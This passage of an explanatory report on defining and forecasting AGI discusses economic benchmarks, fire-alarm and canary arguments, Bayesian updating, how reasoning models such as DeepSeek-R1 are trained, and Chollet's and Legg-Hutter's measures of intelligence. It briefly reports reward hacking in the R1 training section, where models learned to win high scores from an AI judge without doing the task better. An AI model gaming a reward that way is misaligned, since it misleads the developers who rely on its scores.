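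*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancers more than 11.5 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent in the first results, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

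| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | one task from an occupation | one complete freelance project |
| Typical output | documents, spreadsheets, slides | designs, videos, 3D models, games, data reports |
| Standard for success | graders prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | a reasonable client would accept it |
| Best first score (2025) | just under 50% | 2.5% |

The first scores came out within about a month of each other, so progress in AI between the two tests cannot explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from differences in the work tested. Language models are good at producing text and spreadsheets, which make up much of GDPval, but were much worse at the animation and 3D design that many freelance clients wanted.

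Project length probably matters too. A client will not pay for architectural drawings if one file is corrupt or two rooms are missing. Suppose a project has 20 parts that must all be right, and an agent gets each part right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it completes the project only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), even though it would score about 90% on a benchmark that tested the parts separately.

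GDPval's win rate also counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one equally, though an employer would not. A system with a high win rate may still need a person to check everything it produces, which counts against calling it highly autonomous.

Of the two, the Remote Labor Index is closer to what the Charter describes, because it asks for finished work that somebody had paid for. But the 2.5% score was for agents from October 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models, so it is a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. Neither benchmark is a representative sample of the economy. GDPval concentrates on occupations done mostly at a computer, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need continued discussion with the client. Even a perfect score on both would not show that AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

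### What economic definitions get right and wrong

The best argument for an economic definition is that it concerns the effects people want to prepare for. A finance ministry that relies on income tax needs to know whether machines can replace workers, and it can learn little about that from a machine's high score on a memory test. Economic tests can also reveal weaknesses that a list of mental abilities misses, since a client can reject a bad design without knowing which ability the designer lacked.

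Those advantages are greatest when the test uses actual economic results, but the date of AGI then depends partly on how long firms take to adopt AI, as in Omar's forecast. In a post on AI and human agency, OpenAI calls the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for a "capability overhang". It reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computation as a typical user. This only suggests an overhang, because power users may have jobs that suit the technology better. A definition based on what AI *can* do avoids the adoption delay, but it again requires tests like GDPval.

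Profit is a worse measure than adoption. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $100 billion of net income in 2024, mostly from advertising, so a company could pass the reported threshold with products that are far from general. Conversely, if several companies could build AGI, competition might push prices so low that none of them made much profit, even as their systems did most of the world's work. A profit threshold made sense in the contract as protection for investors, who wanted their returns before losing access to the technology, but it gives forecasters little information about when AI will match people.

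Physical work causes a different problem, because the Charter does not exclude it but most attempts to measure progress do. In the imaginary economy, leaving out nurses and drivers would raise the AI's share of work, measured by wages, from 54% to 100%. Someone who expects robots to lag far behind software could forecast AGI decades later if physical work counts than if it doesn't. Surveys of AI researchers avoid this ambiguity when their questions are about the full automation of labor, which covers every occupation.

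A forecasting question could fill most of these gaps by listing the occupations, weighting them by the wages paid in a particular year, and asking whether AI *can* do the work without supervision. Testing this would be the hard part. Experienced professionals had to write and grade the tasks in GDPval, which covers just 44 mostly desk-based occupations. A test of most economically valuable work would have to cover hundreds, including many that involve physical work.

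## What makes a result an early signal of AGI

Nobody has built a test that covers most economically valuable work. Rather than wait for one, forecasters look for early signals of AGI. These are results that appear before AGI does and are more likely if AGI is near than if it is far off.

### The fire alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no early signal of AGI will ever be clear enough for everyone to agree on it. He was answering people who wanted to put off safety work until AGI was visibly close. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organization he co-founded, announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter*.

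"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", by Eliezer Yudkowsky, takes its title from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Five of the eight groups of three real participants did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky argues that people hide their worry to avoid looking foolish, then take each other's calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, since most alarms are false, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expects many signs that AGI is coming, but none that will make people comfortable reacting in the way a fire alarm does.

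One of his arguments, borrowed from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, is that if astronomers spotted an alien ship that would land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once. This argument would hold even if everyone knew the date of AGI. His other arguments are about why people would fail to see AGI coming.

Even inventors often think their invention is far off. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Other experts are in a worse position to predict when an invention will arrive, because that depends on what the best-informed team knows, and they know less than that team.

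Experts also tend to judge what is possible by the tools they have. In 1933, when physicists had to split atoms by laborious bombardment, Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from them "moonshine". In machine learning, the tools change quickly. Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

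Finally, he thinks that many confident forecasts are not based on a model of progress. At one conference, most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and a score of 80% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was 50% to 60%. Within months, a new method reached about 70%.

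The historical cases are weaker evidence than they look, because Yudkowsky picked forecasts that had failed. He grants that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. He argues that the forecasts sounded the same either way, so a listener learns very little from hearing one. A reader of the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 more rolls at the start, and still 20 just before the 1 comes up. But each roll is independent of the earlier ones, and progress in research might not be. If AGI requires a series of steps, and researchers can tell which ones they have taken, the expected wait should get shorter as they go.

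### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky's essay in *Beyond fire alarms*. She agrees with about half of it but doubts that people usually escape danger because of an alarm, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She thinks that when people do leave, it is often because an authority requires it, the noise is unbearable, or the alarm woke them up.

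People have acted on other risks without one decisive event. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence for the theory of ozone depletion, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. By then, smaller groups had been worried enough to investigate. Concern about recombinant DNA also began with a few scientists and grew despite opposition. Grace expects concern about AI to grow in the same way, through evidence, argument and individuals who risk embarrassment. She adds that people build fire alarms. An institution could likewise decide today which AI result will make it act.

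Her evidence is informal, and much of it comes from videos, social media posts and quick reading about past risks. Still, her account suits forecasting better, because a result is useful to a forecaster if it shifts a careful person's estimate, even if it doesn't convince everyone. Yudkowsky himself took the Go program AlphaGo as evidence that existing methods would go further than he had thought, while denying that it was an alarm.

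### How far a result should move a forecast

The size of the shift depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if AGI is near divided by its probability if AGI is not near. Suppose a forecaster uses Ruth's definition of AGI, one system that can do any computer task as well as a typical professional, and gives it a 20% chance of arriving within five years. A new reasoning result then appears, which the forecaster thinks had a 60% chance of appearing if AGI is that close and a 30% chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 2.

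In 100 imaginary futures, AGI arrives within five years in 20, and the result appears in 12 of those. It also appears in 24 of the other 80. The forecaster now knows that the real future is one of these 36, so the chance of AGI within five years is

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 33%

If the result had not appeared, the same reasoning would have lowered the forecast to 12.5%. A forecaster who would raise the estimate after a success but not lower it after a failure is making a mistake.

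| Result | Chance if AGI is within five years | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new reasoning result | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% | 12.5% |
| Another record on a familiar benchmark | 95% | 95% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| A rarer, more surprising result | 30% | 3% | 10 | 71% | 15% |

The benchmark record, however impressive, gives neither optimists nor sceptics a reason to change their forecasts, because both expected it. This is easy to forget when a company announces a score that continues a known trend.

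Choosing the signal after the event is a more serious error. Suppose ten independent results could appear, each with the same 60% and 30% chances, and three of them do. Someone who mentions only those three multiplies three ratios of 2 and gets a 67% chance that AGI is near. But the seven that failed to appear are evidence too, and counting all ten lowers the forecast to about 4%. Real results are rarely independent. One new training method can produce several of them at once, so a forecaster who counts each separately will exaggerate the evidence.

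The 60% and 30% are themselves judgments. Yudkowsky remarks that someone who had watched a thousand Earths develop AI could check how soon AGI follows a computer's victory at Go, but nobody has such records. Writing the numbers down in advance can't make them accurate, but it lets other people see whether two forecasters disagree about the result or started from different forecasts.

### Moving the goalposts

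AI enthusiasts often complain that critics move the goalposts by naming a harder task when a machine does one they had said required real intelligence. According to the explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people once proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was imminent, but few people drew that conclusion when machines met these tests.

Yudkowsky argues that a passed test can turn out to have been a poor proxy, and that this will happen more often than by chance because of what he calls adverse selection. Nobody knows exactly how much intelligence a task requires or how easily a machine can do it by some shortcut, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

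Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone who believed that only a nearly general AI could play chess that well would have thought the victory very unlikely unless AGI was near. But Deep Blue's methods were hard to apply to anything else, so the victory mostly showed that this belief was wrong. AlphaGo's methods were more general, and Yudkowsky thought its success was more informative about AI and less about Go.

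The reply is sound, but a critic could use it to dismiss any result. A critic who had *defined* AGI as passing the test should accept that AGI has arrived or admit to changing the definition. A critic who had treated the test only as a sign of AGI may fairly call it a poor proxy after seeing how the machine passed, but should be able to name the ability the test failed to measure and say what result would be convincing next time. Otherwise sceptics have the same freedom to interpret results afterwards that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to in claims of progress toward AGI.

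### Canaries

One way to avoid such arguments is to choose the signals in advance. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for doing this, named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Researchers ask experts what AI still has to achieve before some major event. The experts then draw a map of these milestones, where an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. A milestone is a canary if many arrows lead out of it, or if it is a bottleneck on the way to something important.

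Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on "high-level machine intelligence", which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the main mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. This is easier than the definition in surveys of AI researchers, where machines must do every task better and more cheaply than workers. For the milestones, they used interviews in which 25 experts from fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience had described the main limitations of current methods. They found three candidate canaries:

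- representations that keep the parts of a problem separate, so that a system can put new contents into the same structure
- flexible memory, which lets a system store knowledge and reuse it in new situations
- the ability to reason about things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention

They expected the first of these to support grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory, and they expected flexible memory to support continual learning. But they drew the map's arrows without a panel of experts, and they call the map "far from definitive". The trial illustrates the method's output but doesn't test whether its warnings are accurate.

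Later systems show that such a map is hard to use, because it is hard to tell when a canary has arrived. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, although the map traces mathematical reasoning and flexible memory back to the same canary. GPT-5 may have the right representations but lack something else that memory requires, or it may have learned mathematics by a route that isn't on the map.

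The timing of a signal also matters. If AGI requires a certain capability, the lack of that capability is good evidence that AGI has not arrived, but the capability may appear decades too early to help much in predicting the date. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that a canary could also come too late, setting off very rapid progress and leaving little time to respond. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same problem with an earlier proposal for canaries by Etzioni, an AI researcher.

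### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) developed a way to measure how useful a signal would be. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applied it to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, rather than to the date of AGI. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). Each gave a probability of extinction, then named events at least 10% likely that would change it substantially. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria.

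Eight superforecasters gave quick forecasts on all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each, and the researchers used these and other ratings to choose a smaller set. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which depends on how far each answer would move the forecast and how likely that answer is, so an event that would move the forecast a lot but almost certainly won't happen scores low.

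They reported the score as the percentage of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. If uncertainty is measured as entropy, as is usual in information theory, the invented result with a likelihood ratio of 2 would remove about 6% of it.

| Question | Where it came from | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | interviews | 6.34% |
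| Do AI systems keep many people from their money, voting or moving freely? | interviews | 3.55% |
| Does revenue from deep learning reach a set level? | interviews | 1.68% |
| Does a machine pass the Turing test in a well-known bet? | forecasting platforms | 0.27% |
| Do machines reach parity with human intelligence? | forecasting platforms | 0.14% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). But the comparison favored the interview questions, because most of them had already been screened for informativeness, partly by the same eight people, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. With so few raters, one high rating could also raise a question's average. And the scores measure how much people *expect* to change their minds, which may differ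 from how much they do when the event happens.

Passing the Turing test could still be informative about AGI despite its low score, because the score concerns extinction risk. These superforecasters put the chance of extinction at only about 0.25%, and someone can believe that AGI is near without believing that it will kill everyone. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, a related study, also found that progress in many AI capabilities did little to explain why people disagreed about the risk. A forecaster who wants to predict when AGI will arrive could use the same method but would have to ask about AGI and collect new ratings.

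### What to look for in a reasoning result

A reasoning result is a good signal if it would be surprising in a world where AGI is far away. Five properties make a result more surprising, because each helps rule out a way of succeeding without broad ability.

| Property | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The problems are new | the system recalled the answers from its training data |
| The ability transfers across fields | the skill is confined to one field, like Deep Blue's |
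| The system had little training on that kind of task | its developers drilled it on thousands of similar problems |
| It succeeds reliably | one lucky attempt out of many produced the result |
| People take the same test under the same conditions | the system had more time, better tools or more help |

These properties make success less likely whether or not AGI is near, but they should reduce its chance more if AGI is far. For example, the rarer result in the earlier table is half as likely as the ordinary reasoning result if AGI is near but only a tenth as likely if it is not, so the likelihood ratio rises from 2 to 10.

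Most results have only some of the properties. A medal-level score at a mathematics olympiad requires solving new problems and is easy to compare with human contestants' scores, but it is weak evidence of ability in other fields. The ARC-AGI puzzles were meant to be unfamiliar, but developers can train a system on similar ones. Reasoning models improved fastest in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so their success there may not carry over to work that is harder to grade.

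A system that showed all five properties in every field of computer work would already be AGI by Ruth's definition. To get a warning years ahead, forecasters therefore have to accept results that have other possible explanations, and change their estimates less in response.

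## The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025

Reasoning models are language models that learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known one, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Both scored far higher in mathematics and programming than earlier models. How much these scores should change a forecast of AGI depends on whether the training produced a general ability to reason or only a skill at solving problems whose answers a computer can check.

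### How a reasoning model learns

OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1, so R1 is the better example. DeepSeek started with an ordinary language model and used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, which it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question. Each is a chain of steps that ends in a final answer.
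2. A program checks the final answers. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one, and it runs computer code on a set of test cases.
3. Each answer earns a reward, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. DeepSeek also rewarded answers for following a set format.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that chains with above-average rewards become more likely and chains with below-average rewards become less likely.

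The size of the adjustment depends on how an answer compares with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here *r* is the answer's reward and *A* is its "advantage". Suppose the model samples only four answers to "What is 17 × 24?", all in the right format, and one is correct.

| Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
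| 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 384 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct chain has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73. If three of the four answers had been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of only 0.58. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs problems that the model already solves some of the time.

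The checker does not evaluate the steps, so a chain of reasoning that reaches 408 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one. DeepSeek chose not to have a second AI model judge the reasoning because it had found that this can lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores from the judge without doing the task better.

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero without any human examples of reasoning. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and at one point it suddenly began writing "wait" much more often before going back over a step. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added human-like examples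 and further rounds of training. This made the answers more readable but barely changed the AIME score, which was 79.8% according to Nature Asia.

Longer chains are one way to use test-time computation, which is computation used while answering rather than during training. Another is to sample many answers and take the most common one. In OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem and 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, while the earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%. R1-Zero reached 86.7% with a vote among 16. OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and more test-time computation. This gave developers a new way to improve their models, although the nine-point gain from voting took 64 times as many attempts.

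These scores are now dated, since later systems have moved on to olympiads and open research problems. Even in 2024 there was reason not to read too much into them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* reported only modest scores for o1 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. A team at Apple later found that AI models did worse on the 2025 AIME exam than on the 2024 one, although people did better. This may be because the 2024 problems had leaked into the models' training data, which the team suggested but could not confirm.

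### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

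Shojaee and colleagues ran each model on puzzles 25 times at each level of difficulty, and a simulator checked every move. They compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used less computation. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero.

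Two further results seemed to show that the failures were due to more than a lack of skill. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had plenty of space left. The models also failed at about the same difficulty when the prompt included the full solution method and they only had to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalize.

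Alex Lawsen replied within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he credits mostly to the AI model Claude Opus, made three main objections:

- **Output limits.** At about ten tokens per move, a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens has no room to list the moves for much more than 12 disks. Some models also cut their lists short and wrote that they were doing so to save space.
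- **Unsolvable puzzles.** River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. The Apple team had included such cases and marked the models wrong for failing them.
- **The form of the answer.** Asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well. Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise result.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases when they revised their paper. They also dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But output limits can't explain the remaining failures. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, the models typically made their first mistake at around move 40. A model that cuts its list short to save space leaves a correct but incomplete list, not one with an illegal move. In River Crossing, models failed with three pairs, which need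 only 11 moves.

The word "collapse" may still suggest a more sudden change than there was. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle almost never, even though its skill at each move stays the same. Compounding errors can't be the whole explanation, because one model got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

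A replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), found that models could solve some River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs, while the Tower of Hanoi remained much harder for them. Solving the large River Crossing puzzles is less impressive than it sounds because the solutions, though long, are repetitive. These puzzles need a boat that holds at least four, which lets one pair ferry all the others across, one pair at a time.

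The disagreement over whether writing a program counts as solving the puzzle is harder to settle with more data. Shojaee and colleagues compare tool use to a student asking for software to do the integrals in a calculus exam that tests whether the student understands them. Lawsen thinks that a correct program shows understanding, and that listing the moves is only typing. If AGI means a system that gets computer work done, the program should count, since a good programmer would also write one. If it means a match for each human mental ability, a model that cannot follow a written procedure for 255 steps falls short. The results describe models from the first half of 2025 and do not set an upper limit on what later ones can do.

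### Does the training add abilities or sharpen old ones?

The reward formula gives some reason to expect a limit, because the model learns only from chains it already produces. Researchers test for this limit with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 99% chance in a hundred.

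To estimate pass@k, researchers take *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of *k* samples includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For the four answers to 17 × 24, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Imagine a test with two problems.

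| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% | nearly 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models on one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when each was given many attempts (large *k*). This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and tested it at intervals.

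| | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more likely to follow good lines of reasoning that it could already produce, but adds no new ones. Copying a stronger model's chains of reasoning did add some.

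Lucky guesses could have produced part of this result. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind the base model's rarest successes. Of 25 hard grade-school problems it had solved, 24 had at least one sound chain. Their programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a guessed program rarely passes every test.

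Researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA trained for longer and reached a different conclusion. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trained model found strategies that its base model did not, even with extensive sampling. In a related report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a small model improved by 54.8% on logic puzzles but only 14.7% in mathematics. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that progress stalled after thousands of training steps and sometimes reversed.

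Experiments from 2026 suggest that both sides were right about different problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics. Success within 1,024 attempts usually fell on mathematics problems, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the larger model's success rose from 34% to 51% on a planning puzzle that it rarely solved. Cheng and colleagues attribute both results to a change in which strategies the model uses. After training, the larger model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. If the training favors a strategy that used to be rare, the model can solve hard problems that need that strategy, but it can no longer solve problems that need a neglected one.

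They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. That is weak evidence of new strategies, because 16 samples can easily miss a rare one. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model seemed to solve 29 problems only after training, but the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

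For a forecaster, pass@256 has limited importance, because a model that is right once in 256 attempts is of little use unless something can pick out the right answer, and outside mathematics and programming often nothing can. Raising pass@1 from 10% to 42% is therefore progress toward a system that can do a job reliably, even if the model gains no new abilities. But if training only made existing abilities more reliable, progress would slow as pass@1 approached the base model's limit, and developers would need better base models to go further. These experiments used small models and far less computation than the leading companies have available, so they don't show where that limit lies for the largest systems.

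### From checkable fields to the rest

Most paid work has no set of correct answers to check against. DeepSeek faced this problem when it trained R1 to be helpful in general conversation. It had to reward answers using an AI model that predicted which ones people would prefer, but it did so only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use led to reward hacking. For reasoning models to do most kinds of work, either developers must find better rewards for these fields or skill must carry over from fields with checkable answers.

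Early results on whether gains from reasoning training carry over to other tasks were encouraging. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared two ways to train the same model on mathematics. Reinforcement learning also improved its scores in other kinds of reasoning and on tasks that need little reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, often made it worse at those tasks. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), practice on algorithmic puzzles raised a small model's scores by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry, although a program can check the answers in those subjects, as it can for the puzzles.

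Later studies gave more reason for caution. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics harmed performance on other tasks less than fine-tuning did, but that the gains outside mathematics were limited. Cheng and colleagues then gave the same mathematics problems to a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a Gemma model, from Google. On many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse. The encouraging study had used a Qwen model, so its result may not hold for other models.

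A general ability to reason should have helped both models, so the mixed results fit better with a collection of strategies, some of which are useful on other tasks. It is also hard to tell how well these strategies transfer to work that a program can't score, because researchers usually measure transfer with benchmarks that a program can score. Tests such as GDPval, in which professionals judge the work, come closer to measuring this, but a rising score doesn't show whether the skill came from mathematics or from direct training on office tasks.

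### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence however much developers train them. One of his arguments is that errors compound. A language model writes one token at a time, and if each token has some chance of making the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with length. Lawsen, who rejects this kind of argument, calculates that at 99.9% accuracy per token, a 10,000-token answer would be flawless less than 0.005% of the time.

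Reasoning models are good evidence against this argument. R1-Zero became more accurate as its chains grew longer, which could not happen if every error made the final answer wrong. Even in the Apple experiments, models recovered from errors on puzzles of medium difficulty, where they tended to try wrong solutions first and reach the right one later in the chain. On the hardest puzzles they often stuck with an early mistake, so the argument still holds to some extent when a model can't tell that it has gone wrong.

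More fundamentally, LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models take in from text. Children use this data to build a world model, an internal sense of how things behave, which lets them predict what an action will do. LeCun thinks machines need to learn in a similar way, largely from video and other sensory data, and to plan by predicting the results of their actions.

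The best reply to LeCun is that text contains more than he expected. In a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, models could answer such questions. LeCun can respond that describing a push is much easier than controlling a robot arm, and the results on mathematics and code don't contradict that.

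His objection therefore matters most to forecasters whose definition of AGI includes physical work. Ruth, whose definition covers only computer work, could agree with him about robots and still expect AGI soon.

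## The ARC-AGI puzzles and learning in unfamiliar situations

A system that has practiced on millions of problems can be very good at them and still be slow to learn anything else. Researchers who see learning as the core of intelligence therefore want to test AI in situations that are new to it. François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-known test of this kind, and in September 2026 an AI model came close to a perfect score on the third version.

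### A measure over every environment

The most general formal definition is older than the puzzles. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boiled down many informal definitions to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned that into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any situation that a computer program could describe and that rewards the agent for what it does. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

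Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that favors simple explanations will do well in the environments with the most weight. Deep Blue would score very low because it does well only at chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment.

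Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because finding K requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method identifies which programs run forever. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore looked for a practical substitute. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

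### Chollet's definition

Chollet (2019) has a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He thinks a single scale for all possible minds is a mistake because human intelligence is itself specialized. People are good at finding the shortest route through a set of points by eye, but they do worse than a very simple computer rule at finding the longest route. He would measure AI on tasks people can do and compare its performance with theirs.

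His main complaint is about tests of skill, because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players at the video game Dota 2. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. In principle, a big enough table listing a good move for each situation could play any video game with almost no ability to generalize.

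Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains from what it is given. His formula has three ingredients besides skill:

- Priors are what the system knows about the task at the start, as a share of the shortest program that solves it.
- Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during practice. Repetition stops counting once the system has learned the lesson.
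- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing after the system has used its priors and found the simplest rule that fits its practice.

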